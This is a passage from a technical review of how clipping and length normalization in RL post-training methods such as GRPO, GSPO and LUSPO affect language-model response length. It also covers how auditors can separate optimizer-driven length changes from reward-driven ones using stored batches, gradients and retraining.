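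Their main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. They trained it on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses to each of 128 problems per batch and four parameter updates per batch. Three runs clipped single tokens, with a lower limit of 0.2 below 1 and different upper limits. A fourth run used GSPO, the method of Zheng and colleagues, which clips whole responses. The table gives the fraction clipped at three points in training:

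| Clipping | Step 4 | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level, upper limit 1.28 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |
| Token-level, upper limit 1.24 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.0028 |
| Token-level, upper limit 1.20 | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0035 |
| Whole responses | 0.153 | 0.120 | 0.085 |

Among the token-level runs, the mismatch grew faster when clipping was stronger. The whole-response run clipped far more, about 0.15 at the start compared with about 0.002, but its mismatch didn't grow abnormally. The amount of clipping therefore can't explain the difference between the two methods. Dong and colleagues blame token-level clipping for giving tokens in the same response unequal weights.

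The clip rates alone don't establish whether clipping causes instability, because instability could also cause more clipping. To test this, Dong and colleagues took the stable whole-response run and multiplied the weights of all tokens with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3. The mismatch grew again, and grew faster with larger factors. Setting those weights to zero also made it grow. Random weights that averaged 1 and didn't depend on the token's probability did not, which suggests that the cause is systematic distortion rather than noise.

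The effect was much weaker in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Its mismatch rose from 0.01059 to 0.01081, while the mixture-of-experts model's rose from 0.01418 to 0.02664 over the same number of updates.

None of these experiments measured response length. They show that small systematic changes to token weights can have large effects over many updates, but they don't show that clipping makes answers longer or shorter. An end token in an unexpected place would often have a probability below 0.1, so the altered weights could well have affected when responses ended. Confirming this would require length measurements from those runs.

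### Clipping whole responses with GSPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \log \rho_{i,t}\right)$$

The sequence-level ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If it leaves the allowed interval in the direction the advantage favors, clipping removes the whole response from the update. Zheng and colleagues argue that the reward applies to the whole response, so the correction for outdated samples should too. They argue that a single token's ratio mostly adds noise, which builds up over long responses.

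GSPO takes the root to keep the ratios of short and long responses in the same numerical range. Without it, changes in a few tokens could change the ratio greatly, and responses of different lengths would need different limits. The allowed interval is also much narrower than in GRPO. In the paper's experiments, it ran from 0.0003 below 1 to 0.0004 above 1 for GSPO, compared with 0.2 below and 0.27 above for GRPO.

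Leaving out the clip, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}_{\text{GSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} s_i A_i\, \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})\right]$$

GSPO gives all tokens in a response the same weight, but it still divides by the response's length. At the first update after sampling, its gradient is identical to GRPO's, so both methods have the same length incentive there. Any difference in length between the two methods must come from later updates, when their ratios and clipping rules differ.

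Clipping still depends on length after the root is taken. If one token of D becomes 20% less likely and the others don't change, D's ratio falls by about 0.0002 and stays inside the interval. The same change to one token of C lowers C's ratio by about 0.0022, so the clip removes C. Random changes in token probabilities average out more over a long response than over a short one. Length would make no difference if every token's probability changed by the same factor. But dividing by length also gives each token of a short response a larger update, so short responses probably leave the interval more often. Zheng and colleagues report the average fraction of clipped tokens, but not how it varies with length.

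"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO with GRPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch. GSPO reached higher training accuracy and better benchmark scores with the same computation, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens, as a fraction of the total. GRPO also needed Routing Replay, which computes the ratios using the experts selected during sampling. Without it, about 10% of the experts selected for the same response changed after each update, which made token ratios fluctuate sharply. The paper has no response-length curves.

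The benefit seems to come from the clipping rule rather than from weighting responses by $s_i$. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares a GSPO-style method on Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without the ratio as a weight. Both versions clipped whole responses, and their reward curves mostly overlapped. The overlap is unsurprising, since a ratio that must stay within a few ten-thousandths of 1 hardly changes any weight.

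Whole-response clipping also has drawbacks. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it discards tokens whose probabilities have barely changed along with those that have moved too far. A response can also stay within the clipping interval when the probabilities in some parts of it have changed a lot, because the average hides those changes.

### Why GSPO might shorten answers

Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss function. Response length rose under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO. Because both methods divide by response length, this division alone can't explain the difference.

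Their explanation is that clipping upsets the rough balance they see in GRPO between the preferences for short correct answers and for long wrong ones. GSPO clips many more tokens than GRPO does, and trainers often set the upper limit on the probability ratio further from 1 than the lower limit, a technique from *DAPO* called Clip-Higher. Wrong answers then reach their limit sooner than correct ones, so clipping removes more of them. Correct answers dominate the remaining update, and dividing by length favours the short ones.

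The example group allows a test of this reasoning. The table gives the change in mean length, in tokens per percentage point of success rate, when the clip removes different responses. The middle column divides by length, as GSPO does, and the last weights all tokens equally:

| Responses removed | Divided by length | Equal token weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| C (short, wrong) | −3.7 | −5.5 |
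| D (long, wrong) | +2.9 | +0.5 |
| C and D | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| A and B (correct) | +4.9 | −2.5 |

Under length division, removing both wrong answers makes responses shrink instead of grow, as Liu, Yin and colleagues argue. The effect also depends on which wrong answers the clip removes. Removing only C makes responses shorter, but removing only D makes them grow even faster than when both are kept. If short responses do leave GSPO's interval more easily, the clip would remove answers like C more often, which would help explain the collapse.

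The paper doesn't report clip rates separately for correct and wrong answers, so the imbalance its explanation depends on remains an assumption. A GSPO run with equal upper and lower clipping limits would show how much Clip-Higher contributes.

### The LUSPO correction

Their remedy is Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO), which multiplies each response's GSPO loss by its length. This cancels the division:

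$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}_{\text{LUSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} s_i A_i \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})\right]$$

LUSPO is therefore GSPO with a constant normalizer. It removes the bias from loss aggregation but still clips whole responses. In the last column of the table above, removing D changes the length pressure from −2.5 to +0.5, so LUSPO is still biased with respect to length once clipping takes effect.

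Liu, Yin and colleagues compared the two methods on text models, with limits of 0.002 below 1 and 0.0025 above it, more than six times as wide as those of Zheng and colleagues. Accuracy in the next table is the average over four mathematics benchmarks for the smaller model, and over AIME 2024 and 2025 for the larger one:

| Model | GSPO length | LUSPO length | GSPO accuracy | LUSPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
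| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

On the validation set, LUSPO's answers were 51% longer for the smaller model and 63% longer for the larger one. Since the two methods differ only in the length factor, this is strong evidence that dividing by length makes answers shorter when the trainer clips whole responses. The larger gradients from multiplying by length should have little effect, because the experiments used AdamW.

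Liu, Chen and colleagues found the opposite with token-level clipping, where answers stayed shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO. The two findings are compatible, because whether the pressure is toward longer or shorter answers depends on which responses remain in the update and how their lengths vary.

In the vision-language experiments, LUSPO prevented the collapse. It averaged 45.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 44.0% for GRPO and 43.6% for GSPO. Confirming that length division matters less in GRPO would require a fourth run with token-level clipping and no length division.

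Under GSPO, answer length collapsed when the model was trained on ViRL39K alone, but grew when the researchers added mathematics problems. On the mixed data, LUSPO's answers were still longer than GSPO's, and its average score was 45.9%, compared with 43.6% for GSPO. In these experiments, removing length division consistently made answers longer than they would otherwise have been, but the data helped determine whether they grew or shrank overall.

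Liu, Yin and colleagues also suggest that the loss favours short answers when accuracy is high and long answers when it is low. GRPO's advantages alone don't support this, because correct and wrong answers have equal total weight in any mixed group. Clipping would first have to make those totals unequal.

### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards offer another way to study clipping. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did not reliably help other models, and Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

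Much of the gain came as the model wrote Python code in more of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% before training to 95.6% after training on random rewards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than those without.

The gain is puzzling because a random reward contains no information about the response. Each advantage averages zero and is independent of the response's length, so the expected update at the first step after sampling is zero. This holds even when the loss divides by response length. A consistent trend in length during such a run would therefore have to come from later updates, including the effect of clipping, or from a part of the loss that doesn't depend on the random reward. (The next section uses this property to build a control run.)

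Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. After the first update, clipping stops reinforcing unlikely tokens once they pass the upper limit, but very likely tokens can never reach that limit. On average, this strengthens the model's existing habits, which here included the useful habit of writing code.

To test this, they removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, enlarged the mini-batch so that each batch of responses produced only one update, or sampled fewer responses for the same purpose. With clipping, accuracy rose by about 21 points and code became more common. Without it, they found no robust improvement over 650 training steps, although some runs improved by chance. Only the first method isolates clipping, because the other two also change the batch sizes.

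The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

### Doubts about the clipping explanation

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, training data and clipping limit, and got different results. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The clip removed at most 0.2% of tokens at any point. They conclude that clipping bias doesn't cause the gains.

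They also support this by calculating that, for their settings, the unclipped part of the objective is on average at least 17 times as large in absolute value as the correction from upper clipping. This isn't conclusive, because with random rewards the unclipped part is as likely to be positive as negative and largely averages out, whereas a small correction that always favours the same tokens could add up over many updates. Dong and colleagues' comparison of biased and random weights supports this possibility, though it concerned a different effect.

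The conflicting runs are harder to explain. Both groups found that results vary widely across runs without clipping, so differences between a few runs could be due to chance. Their prompts also differed, and Shao and colleagues report that the model's initial accuracy is very sensitive to the prompt.

Chen and colleagues found that under random rewards, clipping steadily lowered entropy, while entropy rose without it. This fits Shao and colleagues' account, in which clipping concentrates the model on what it already tends to write. The two papers disagree about whether that concentration improves accuracy.

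Chen and colleagues propose that strong models improve when trained on random rewards because those rewards mislabel fewer of their answers in harmful ways. But under the paper's formula, the expected advantage of correct answers is zero with random rewards, no matter how accurate the model is. The proposal can therefore explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve on average.

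Other researchers suspect contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retested random and inverted rewards for this reason, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. Chen and colleagues object that a distilled Llama model also gained from random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain similarly. The Qwen result suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce the gains, but the Llama result doesn't rule it out, since Chen and colleagues say that both that model's base model and its teacher show signs of contamination.

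Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the size of such gains. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which are easy to add.

The main texts of *Spurious Rewards* and *Exploration vs Exploitation* don't report response length. If clipping strengthens behaviours the model already has, it could also keep response lengths closer to the model's usual length. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as another behaviour that training can bring out, which would tend to shorten answers. Comparing length curves from runs with and without clipping would test both possibilities.

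## How an auditor can tell the optimizer's incentive from the reward's

An auditor with a run's stored batches can estimate both incentives without further training by comparing the length pressure from the run's actual token weights with the pressure from equal weights. Recomputing gradients from a checkpoint takes more compute but relies on fewer simplifying assumptions. Only retraining shows how a setting affects length by the end of a run. A control run trained on random rewards can't detect the bias from dividing by response length.

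### The records an audit needs

The summary statistics that training libraries log by default aren't enough, because the calculation needs the reward, length and weight of every response.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Raw reward components and processed reward | Scaling, whitening or clipping can change the length incentive between the two |
| Advantages before and after normalization | They show each group's baseline and divisor |
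| Effective token weights and clip masks | They include everything the trainer does after computing the advantage |
| Length and truncation flag of every sampled response | Averages mislead if the trainer has already discarded some responses |
| Prompt and group of every response, including filtered groups | The covariance has to be taken within each prompt |
| Log-probabilities from both the sampling and the training program | Differences between them can trigger clipping |
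| Aggregation rule, micro-batch size, clip limits, token limit, code version | An algorithm's name doesn't determine its token weights |
| Some checkpoints with the optimizer's internal state | Recomputing an update requires both |

For the first update on a batch, an auditor can rebuild the weights from the advantages, lengths and settings. For later updates, the auditor also needs the probability ratios or the clip masks.

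Verma's practitioner's book, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), recommends two files that cover part of this list. A run manifest records the aggregation rule, whether advantages are divided by the standard deviation, where the KL penalty applies, the random seeds and the software versions. A log with one line per response holds the full text, each reward component, a truncation flag and the version of the reward code. The book's templates leave out advantages, clip limits and micro-batch size.

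The manifest should record the formula as well as the setting's name, because even experienced practitioners disagree about which rule has the bias. Verma blames token-mean aggregation for rewarding length and recommends sequence-mean aggregation instead. Liu, Chen and colleagues make the opposite diagnosis. In the four-response group, following Verma's advice would replace pressure towards shorter responses with pressure towards longer ones.

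Group filters change both the training data and what gets logged. *NGRPO* (2025) reports longer training responses and lower average rewards for two methods that discard groups in which every answer is correct. It attributes the length to the harder problems that remain, and the lower rewards to the removal of the highest-scoring groups. An auditor who saw only the surviving groups could mistake these changes for an effect of the loss function.

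The records should include the sampling program's probabilities because they can differ from the trainer's even before the first update. Verma generated responses using Qwen3-30B-A3B with its weights compressed to 4 bits, and found that 18.6% of token ratios fell outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. If the trainer computes its ratios from the sampler's probabilities, clipping can affect the first step of such a run.

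Outside auditors would probably have to ask the developer for these records. A brief search in October 2026 found no audit standard, system card or safety case that disclosed a run's aggregation, normalization and clipping settings, though the search was too limited to show that none exists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Governance documents such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are much broader and cover how to assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

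### Covariances from stored batches

The cheapest calculation applies the covariance formula twice, first to the raw advantage (the logged reward minus the group mean) and then to the implied reward. Dividing each result by the matching gain in reward puts both on the same scale:

```
for each prompt q in the stored batches:
    mu_L, mu_R = mean length and mean reward of extra responses to q
    for each response i sampled for q:
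        raw     = R[i] - mean(R over the group)
        implied = effective weight of one token of i   # 0 if discarded

        length_raw += raw     * (L[i] - mu_L)
        gain_raw   += raw     * (R[i] - mu_R)
        length_run += implied * (L[i] - mu_L)
        gain_run   += implied * (R[i] - mu_R)

reward_share    = length_raw / gain_raw      # tokens per unit of reward
total           = length_run / gain_run
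optimizer_share = total - reward_share
```

The effective weight already contains the advantage, so it equals the implied reward up to a constant that cancels in the division. If A to D are the only responses the model can produce, the reward's share is −2.5 tokens per percentage point of success rate. GRPO's total is +2.1, and subtracting the reward's share gives +4.6 for the optimizer's share.

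The extra responses prevent a bias in small groups. An error in the mean length cancels when the raw advantages in a group add up to zero, as they do with equal weights. With division by length, the implied rewards don't add up to zero, so using the group's own mean length distorts the result. If the trainer draws groups at random from the four example responses, the average length covariance is 86% of its correct value in groups of 16 and 45% in groups of four, and it has the wrong sign in groups of two. Sampling a few more responses from the same checkpoint, or using another group for the same prompt, removes this bias.

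The auditor can estimate the remaining uncertainty by resampling whole prompts with replacement and repeating the calculation. Resampling single responses would understate the uncertainty, because responses in a group share a baseline. If either reward gain is close to zero, the ratio is unreliable, and it's better to report the covariances instead.

A theorem in He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *IAPO*, supports taking the difference between two updates. Their method gives more credit to tokens that carry more information about the final answer. They prove that after one small step from the same model, the difference in mean length between their method and GRPO is proportional to the covariance between length and a weighted sum of token gradients, whereas the implied reward is a single number per response. When clipping gives tokens in the same response different weights, the code above can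 only approximate those weights by their average.

An even simpler check is whether correct answers are longer than wrong ones. *Cliff* derives this check by summing the advantages of all the tokens in a group. It concludes that GRPO lengthens responses if and only if correct answers are longer, and that the model therefore has no length incentive to exploit. The derivation gives every token its full advantage, so it assumes equal token weights and omits the effect of dividing by length. In the example group, correct answers are shorter than wrong ones on average, yet GRPO with sequence-mean aggregation makes responses longer.

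The covariance calculation assumes that training can change each response's probability separately, so the auditor needs gradients to detect a push on an opening word that all the responses share, or an effect of one prompt's update on answers to another.

### Gradients of one batch under several rules

An auditor with a checkpoint can compute the gradient of one stored batch under each aggregation rule and check whether it points towards longer responses. The gradient of mean length follows from the policy-gradient identity, with length in place of reward:

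$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\big[(L - \mathbb{E}[L])\, S\big]$$

The dot product of this vector with an update $g$ gives the first-order change in length. There is no need to store the length gradient, because rescoring a separate set of $M$ responses before and after a small step gives the same number:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[L] \cdot g \approx \frac{1}{M\epsilon} \sum_{j=1}^{M} (L_j - \bar{L}_j)\Big( \log \pi_{\theta + \epsilon g}(o_j \mid q_j) - \log \pi_\theta(o_j \mid q_j) \Big)$$

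Here $\bar{L}_j$ is the mean length of the separate responses to prompt $q_j$. If a step raises the probability of longer-than-average responses, the sum is positive. The procedure is:

1. Load the checkpoint that wrote the batch, and sample several new responses to each of a fixed set of prompts.
2. Compute the batch's gradient with equal token weights, with the run's own rule, and with any other rule of interest.
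3. Take a small step along each gradient, starting from the same parameters each time.
4. Rescore the new responses, and calculate the change in length and the change in expected reward.

The change in reward comes from the same formula, with rewards in place of lengths. Dividing the change in length by the change in reward again gives tokens per unit of reward. The auditor should keep the parameters in full precision because rounding can erase a small step.

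Rescoring the training batch itself would bias the result. An update computed from a response changes that response's probability more than the probability of similar responses, so the calculation would partly repeat the covariance estimate instead of testing how the update generalizes.

The main practical problem is noise. The variance of a response's gradient grows with its length, and the length gradient also multiplies each response by its distance from the mean length. If the variance is exactly proportional to length, as He, Luo and colleagues assume, response D accounts for about 94% of the noise in the example group. A few very long responses can therefore determine the result, so the auditor should repeat the calculation on several batches. Part of the noise cancels when the auditor compares the rules, because they all use the same responses.

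AdamW creates a further problem because it rescales the gradient differently for each parameter. Suppose that raising one parameter makes responses longer and raising another makes them shorter by the same amount. If the raw gradient is 3 for the first and 1 for the second, its dot product with the length gradient (1, −1) is +2. If recent gradients of the first parameter were ten times as large as those of the second, the rescaled update is proportional to 0.3 and 1, and the dot product is −0.7. An auditor using the raw gradient would predict longer responses, but the actual step makes them shorter. The auditor can avoid this error for a given step by loading the saved optimizer state, applying the real step, and rescoring the responses.

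Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose a similar method for reinforcement learning in general. They define a behaviour as any number calculated from the model's action probabilities. To find its causes, they suggest taking the dot product of its gradient and the training loss gradient, but they don't implement the method. Their examples evaluate the model on a fixed set of situations, which requires no new sampling. Mean length doesn't fit this design because it depends on text the model writes itself. The average probability of the end token at fixed points in stored responses would fit and would probably be less noisy, but it would miss changes in what the model writes before those points.

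The same approach can separate other parts of the loss. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) splits a PPO update into contributions from the reward, the KL penalty and clipping to explain why a model's summaries lose emotional tone. Projecting each contribution onto the length gradient would show whether the KL penalty or clipping lengthens responses. Loss aggregation affects how every contribution is averaged, so this split wouldn't isolate it, and the auditor would still have to recompute the gradient under another aggregation rule.

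### Retraining with one setting changed

The only direct way to test what a setting does over a whole run is to retrain with one normalization changed and the reward, data, filters and sampling settings kept the same. A plain comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO doesn't meet this condition, because Dr. GRPO changes two normalizations.

Several seeds are necessary because length can differ between runs with identical settings. Verma uses the standard formula for the number of seeds per setting, with 95% confidence and 80% power:

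$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. Verma applies the formula to accuracy, where a standard deviation of 5 points means detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 seeds. For length, if the final average has a standard deviation of 10% between seeds, detecting a 10% effect also takes about 16 seeds per setting, while a 20% effect takes about 4.

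Liu, Yin and colleagues don't report repeated seeds for their comparison of GSPO with LUSPO. But even if length varied by 20% between seeds, about three seeds per setting would be enough to detect differences as large as the 51% and 63% they found, so chance is unlikely to explain both. An auditor would need to measure the spread between seeds to judge smaller effects.

### The blind spot of random rewards

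In an on-policy run, a random reward is a poor control for detecting a length incentive from the optimizer, because the expected update is zero whether or not the loss divides by length. This is true even though a random reward carries no information about the response, so any change in length should come from the optimizer.

Suppose each reward is drawn independently of the response, as in the coin-flip experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The advantages depend only on the rewards, so they are independent of the responses too. They add up to zero within a group, and every position in the group is equivalent, so each advantage has an expected value of zero. With division by length, the expected contribution of response $i$ is

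$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\, S_i\right] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_i}{|o_i|}\right] = 0$$

The same holds for token-mean aggregation, for division by the group's standard deviation, and for dropping truncated responses, because none of these makes the advantage depend on the response. Shuffling real rewards within each group fails to detect the same effects.

A flat length curve under random rewards is not evidence that the loss is neutral. In the earlier decomposition, the expected update with baseline $b$ and weight $w$ is $\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[wR] - b\,\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[w]$. These two terms cancel if the reward is independent of the response and has mean $b$, but they generally do not cancel with a real reward.

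Random rewards can reveal clipping effects, because after the first update the clip depends on both the sign of the advantage and the change in each token's probability. The auditor should compare runs with and without clipping, because noise alone can also change average length over many updates. For example, suppose a model stops at each token with a fixed probability and averages 100 tokens. If noise is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of stopping by 0.5, the average over both cases is about 113 tokens, because length changes more when the stopping probability falls than when it rises.

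A constant reward is even less informative, because GRPO's advantages are all zero when every response in a group gets the same score. The reward then produces no update, and only other terms, such as a KL penalty or weight decay, can change the model. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran into this problem in *Sample What You Say* when they trained models to sample from a stated probability distribution. They wanted to score a whole group by how well its answers matched the distribution, but that would have given every response in the group the same score.

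An auditor can test for length division by setting every advantage to +1 after the baseline subtraction. With a constant normalizer, the expected update would be zero, because a constant advantage acts like a constant baseline. With division by length, the update would follow the gradient of average inverse length and favour shorter responses. A simpler test, which needs no training, is to give the loss function two made-up responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens with the same advantage and compare the loss gradients with respect to each token's log-probability. If the gradients are ten times as large for the short response, the code divides by length. These tests detect the division, but don't measure how much it affects training with the real reward.

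### Signs in the length curves

Length curves can help even when token weights are missing, provided that they separate correct from wrong answers and follow the same prompts throughout. Let $p$ be the success rate on a prompt, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ the mean lengths of its correct and wrong answers. With a bar for the average of the values at two checkpoints, the change in mean length is exactly

$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[L] = \Delta p\,(\bar{m}_+ - \bar{m}_-) + \bar{p}\,\Delta m_+ + (1-\bar{p})\,\Delta m_-$$

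The term with $\Delta p$ comes from giving more correct answers, and the other two come from changes in length within each kind of answer. Suppose the success rate rises from 50% to 70%, correct answers shrink from 300 tokens to 280, and wrong ones grow from 550 to 700. The overall average falls from 425 tokens to 406, which hides the growth of the wrong answers. The higher success rate accounts for −67 tokens of the change, and length changes within correct and wrong answers together account for +48.

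With a 0/1 reward, equal weights and separately adjustable probabilities, the changes within correct and wrong answers would be zero to first order. In a real network they also include whatever the model has learned about solving the problem, so they aren't a direct measure of the optimizer's share. Several patterns are more specific:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers lengthen and correct ones shorten on the same prompts | Division by response length | Different effects of positive and negative updates in a shared network |
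| Average length changes, but correct and wrong answers keep their lengths | The reward, through the success rate | A change in the mix of prompts |
| The trend depends on micro-batch size | Separate averaging in each micro-batch | Variation between seeds |
| In all-correct groups, a larger length penalty has no stronger effect | Division by the group's standard deviation | A lower limit on the reward |
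| Adding a constant to every score changes length in PPO | Subtracting the mean from token rewards | A fixed score for unfinished answers |
| The trend disappears with one update per batch | Ratio clipping | Outdated samples |
| Raising the token limit reverses the trend | Zero reward for truncated answers | Special treatment of truncated answers in the loss |

The alternative in the first row also fits the one-sided training runs in Park et al. and Tang et al.

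An auditor can check the recorded aggregation setting against the logged policy loss. In GRPO without a KL penalty, a nonzero loss before the first update on a batch rules out both sequence-mean and Balanced Aggregation, but a loss of zero doesn't identify the rule with certainty.

### Reward gains at a fixed length

A related, older method estimates how much of a model's gain in reward comes from changes in response length. In 2023, most reinforcement learning for language models used PPO with a reward model trained on human preferences, and responses usually got longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced most of this increase to the reward models, though researchers had largely dismissed it as a side effect of PPO.

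"A Long Way to Go" sorts responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. It measures how much the average reward rose in each bucket, then averages these gains, weighted by the number of responses in each bucket, to get the non-length reward gain. The rest of the total gain comes from responses moving to buckets with higher rewards.

They applied this to 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three data sets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). The last two columns show the non-length share of the reward gain:

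| Data set | Tokens before | Tokens after PPO | Standard PPO | PPO with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. However, lengths before and after standard PPO overlapped little on WebGPT and Stack, so few buckets allowed a direct comparison. For this reason, runs were added with a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together. The higher share on Stack may be partly because the original answers were already close to the length limit.

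Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to PPO. Many shortened the responses, but the responses were always longer than before training, which is one reason they blamed the reward models. One change subtracted a running mean from the scores and divided them by a running standard deviation. With the same reward model, this reduced the average length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 128. Rescaling the scores also changes their weight relative to the KL penalty, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any single normalization, but it shows that the reward model alone didn't determine the length.

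"A Long Way to Go" (Singhal et al., 2023) didn't vary the loss denominator. Its experiments used TRL, whose PPO code divided the loss by response length when Liu, Chen and colleagues examined it in 2025. If the 2023 version did the same, that division may have caused some of the growth in response length. The paper's stratified analysis can't show whether it did, because it measures how reward varies with length, not why length changed.

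For a modern run with thousands of tokens per response, the method needs wider buckets for longer responses, such as 500 to 1,000 tokens and 1,000 to 2,000. It should also compare answers to the same prompts, since hard problems tend to have long answers and low rewards. The total gain then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta R = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_b n_b\, \Delta R_b}{\sum_b n_b}}_{\text{gain at fixed length}} + \text{gain from the change in length}$$

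Here $n_b$ is the number of responses in bucket $b$ and $\Delta R_b$ is the change in their average reward. If responses have grown a lot but the last term is zero or negative, the growth didn't increase the reward, and the optimizer is more likely to be the cause. A large positive term is harder to interpret, because the reward may have caused the growth, or the optimizer may have caused it while the reward happened to rise with length.

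### Where the separation breaks down

The optimizer's share depends on which responses the reward favours, so the two shares aren't independent. Swapping the correct and wrong answers in the example group changes the optimizer's share from +4.6 tokens per percentage point to −4.6. An auditor can therefore report the optimizer's share for a particular run and stage of training, but not a fixed length bias for an algorithm.

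The effect of one normalization can depend on which others are already applied. Suppose the trainer both divides by length and drops response D because it was truncated. Adding length division first raises the pressure by 4.6 tokens per percentage point, from −2.5 to +2.1, but adding it after dropping D raises it by only 2.4, from +0.5 to +2.9. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, attributes 3.5 to length division and 1.9 to dropping D. These sum to the total change of 5.4, but averaging is a convention, and an auditor can avoid relying on it by reporting all four pressures.

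Feedback during training is a more serious limitation. Suppose length division makes wrong answers longer early in a run, until many of them reach the token limit. In later batches, long answers fail more often, and the covariance calculation attributes to the reward a strong pressure towards shorter responses. With equal weights from the start, this link between length and failure might never have developed. Summing the estimated shares over all batches therefore doesn't give the length the run would have reached with another rule.

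Short branches from a saved checkpoint can show how soon this matters. The auditor continues training under each rule for, for example, 10, 50 and 200 steps, and compares the lengths with the first-order prediction. Once the lengths diverge from the prediction, only the branches provide evidence. The earliest steps also need caution, because every branch inherits the optimizer's running averages of past gradients from training under the original rule. These averages still affect the size and direction of updates until newer gradients replace them.
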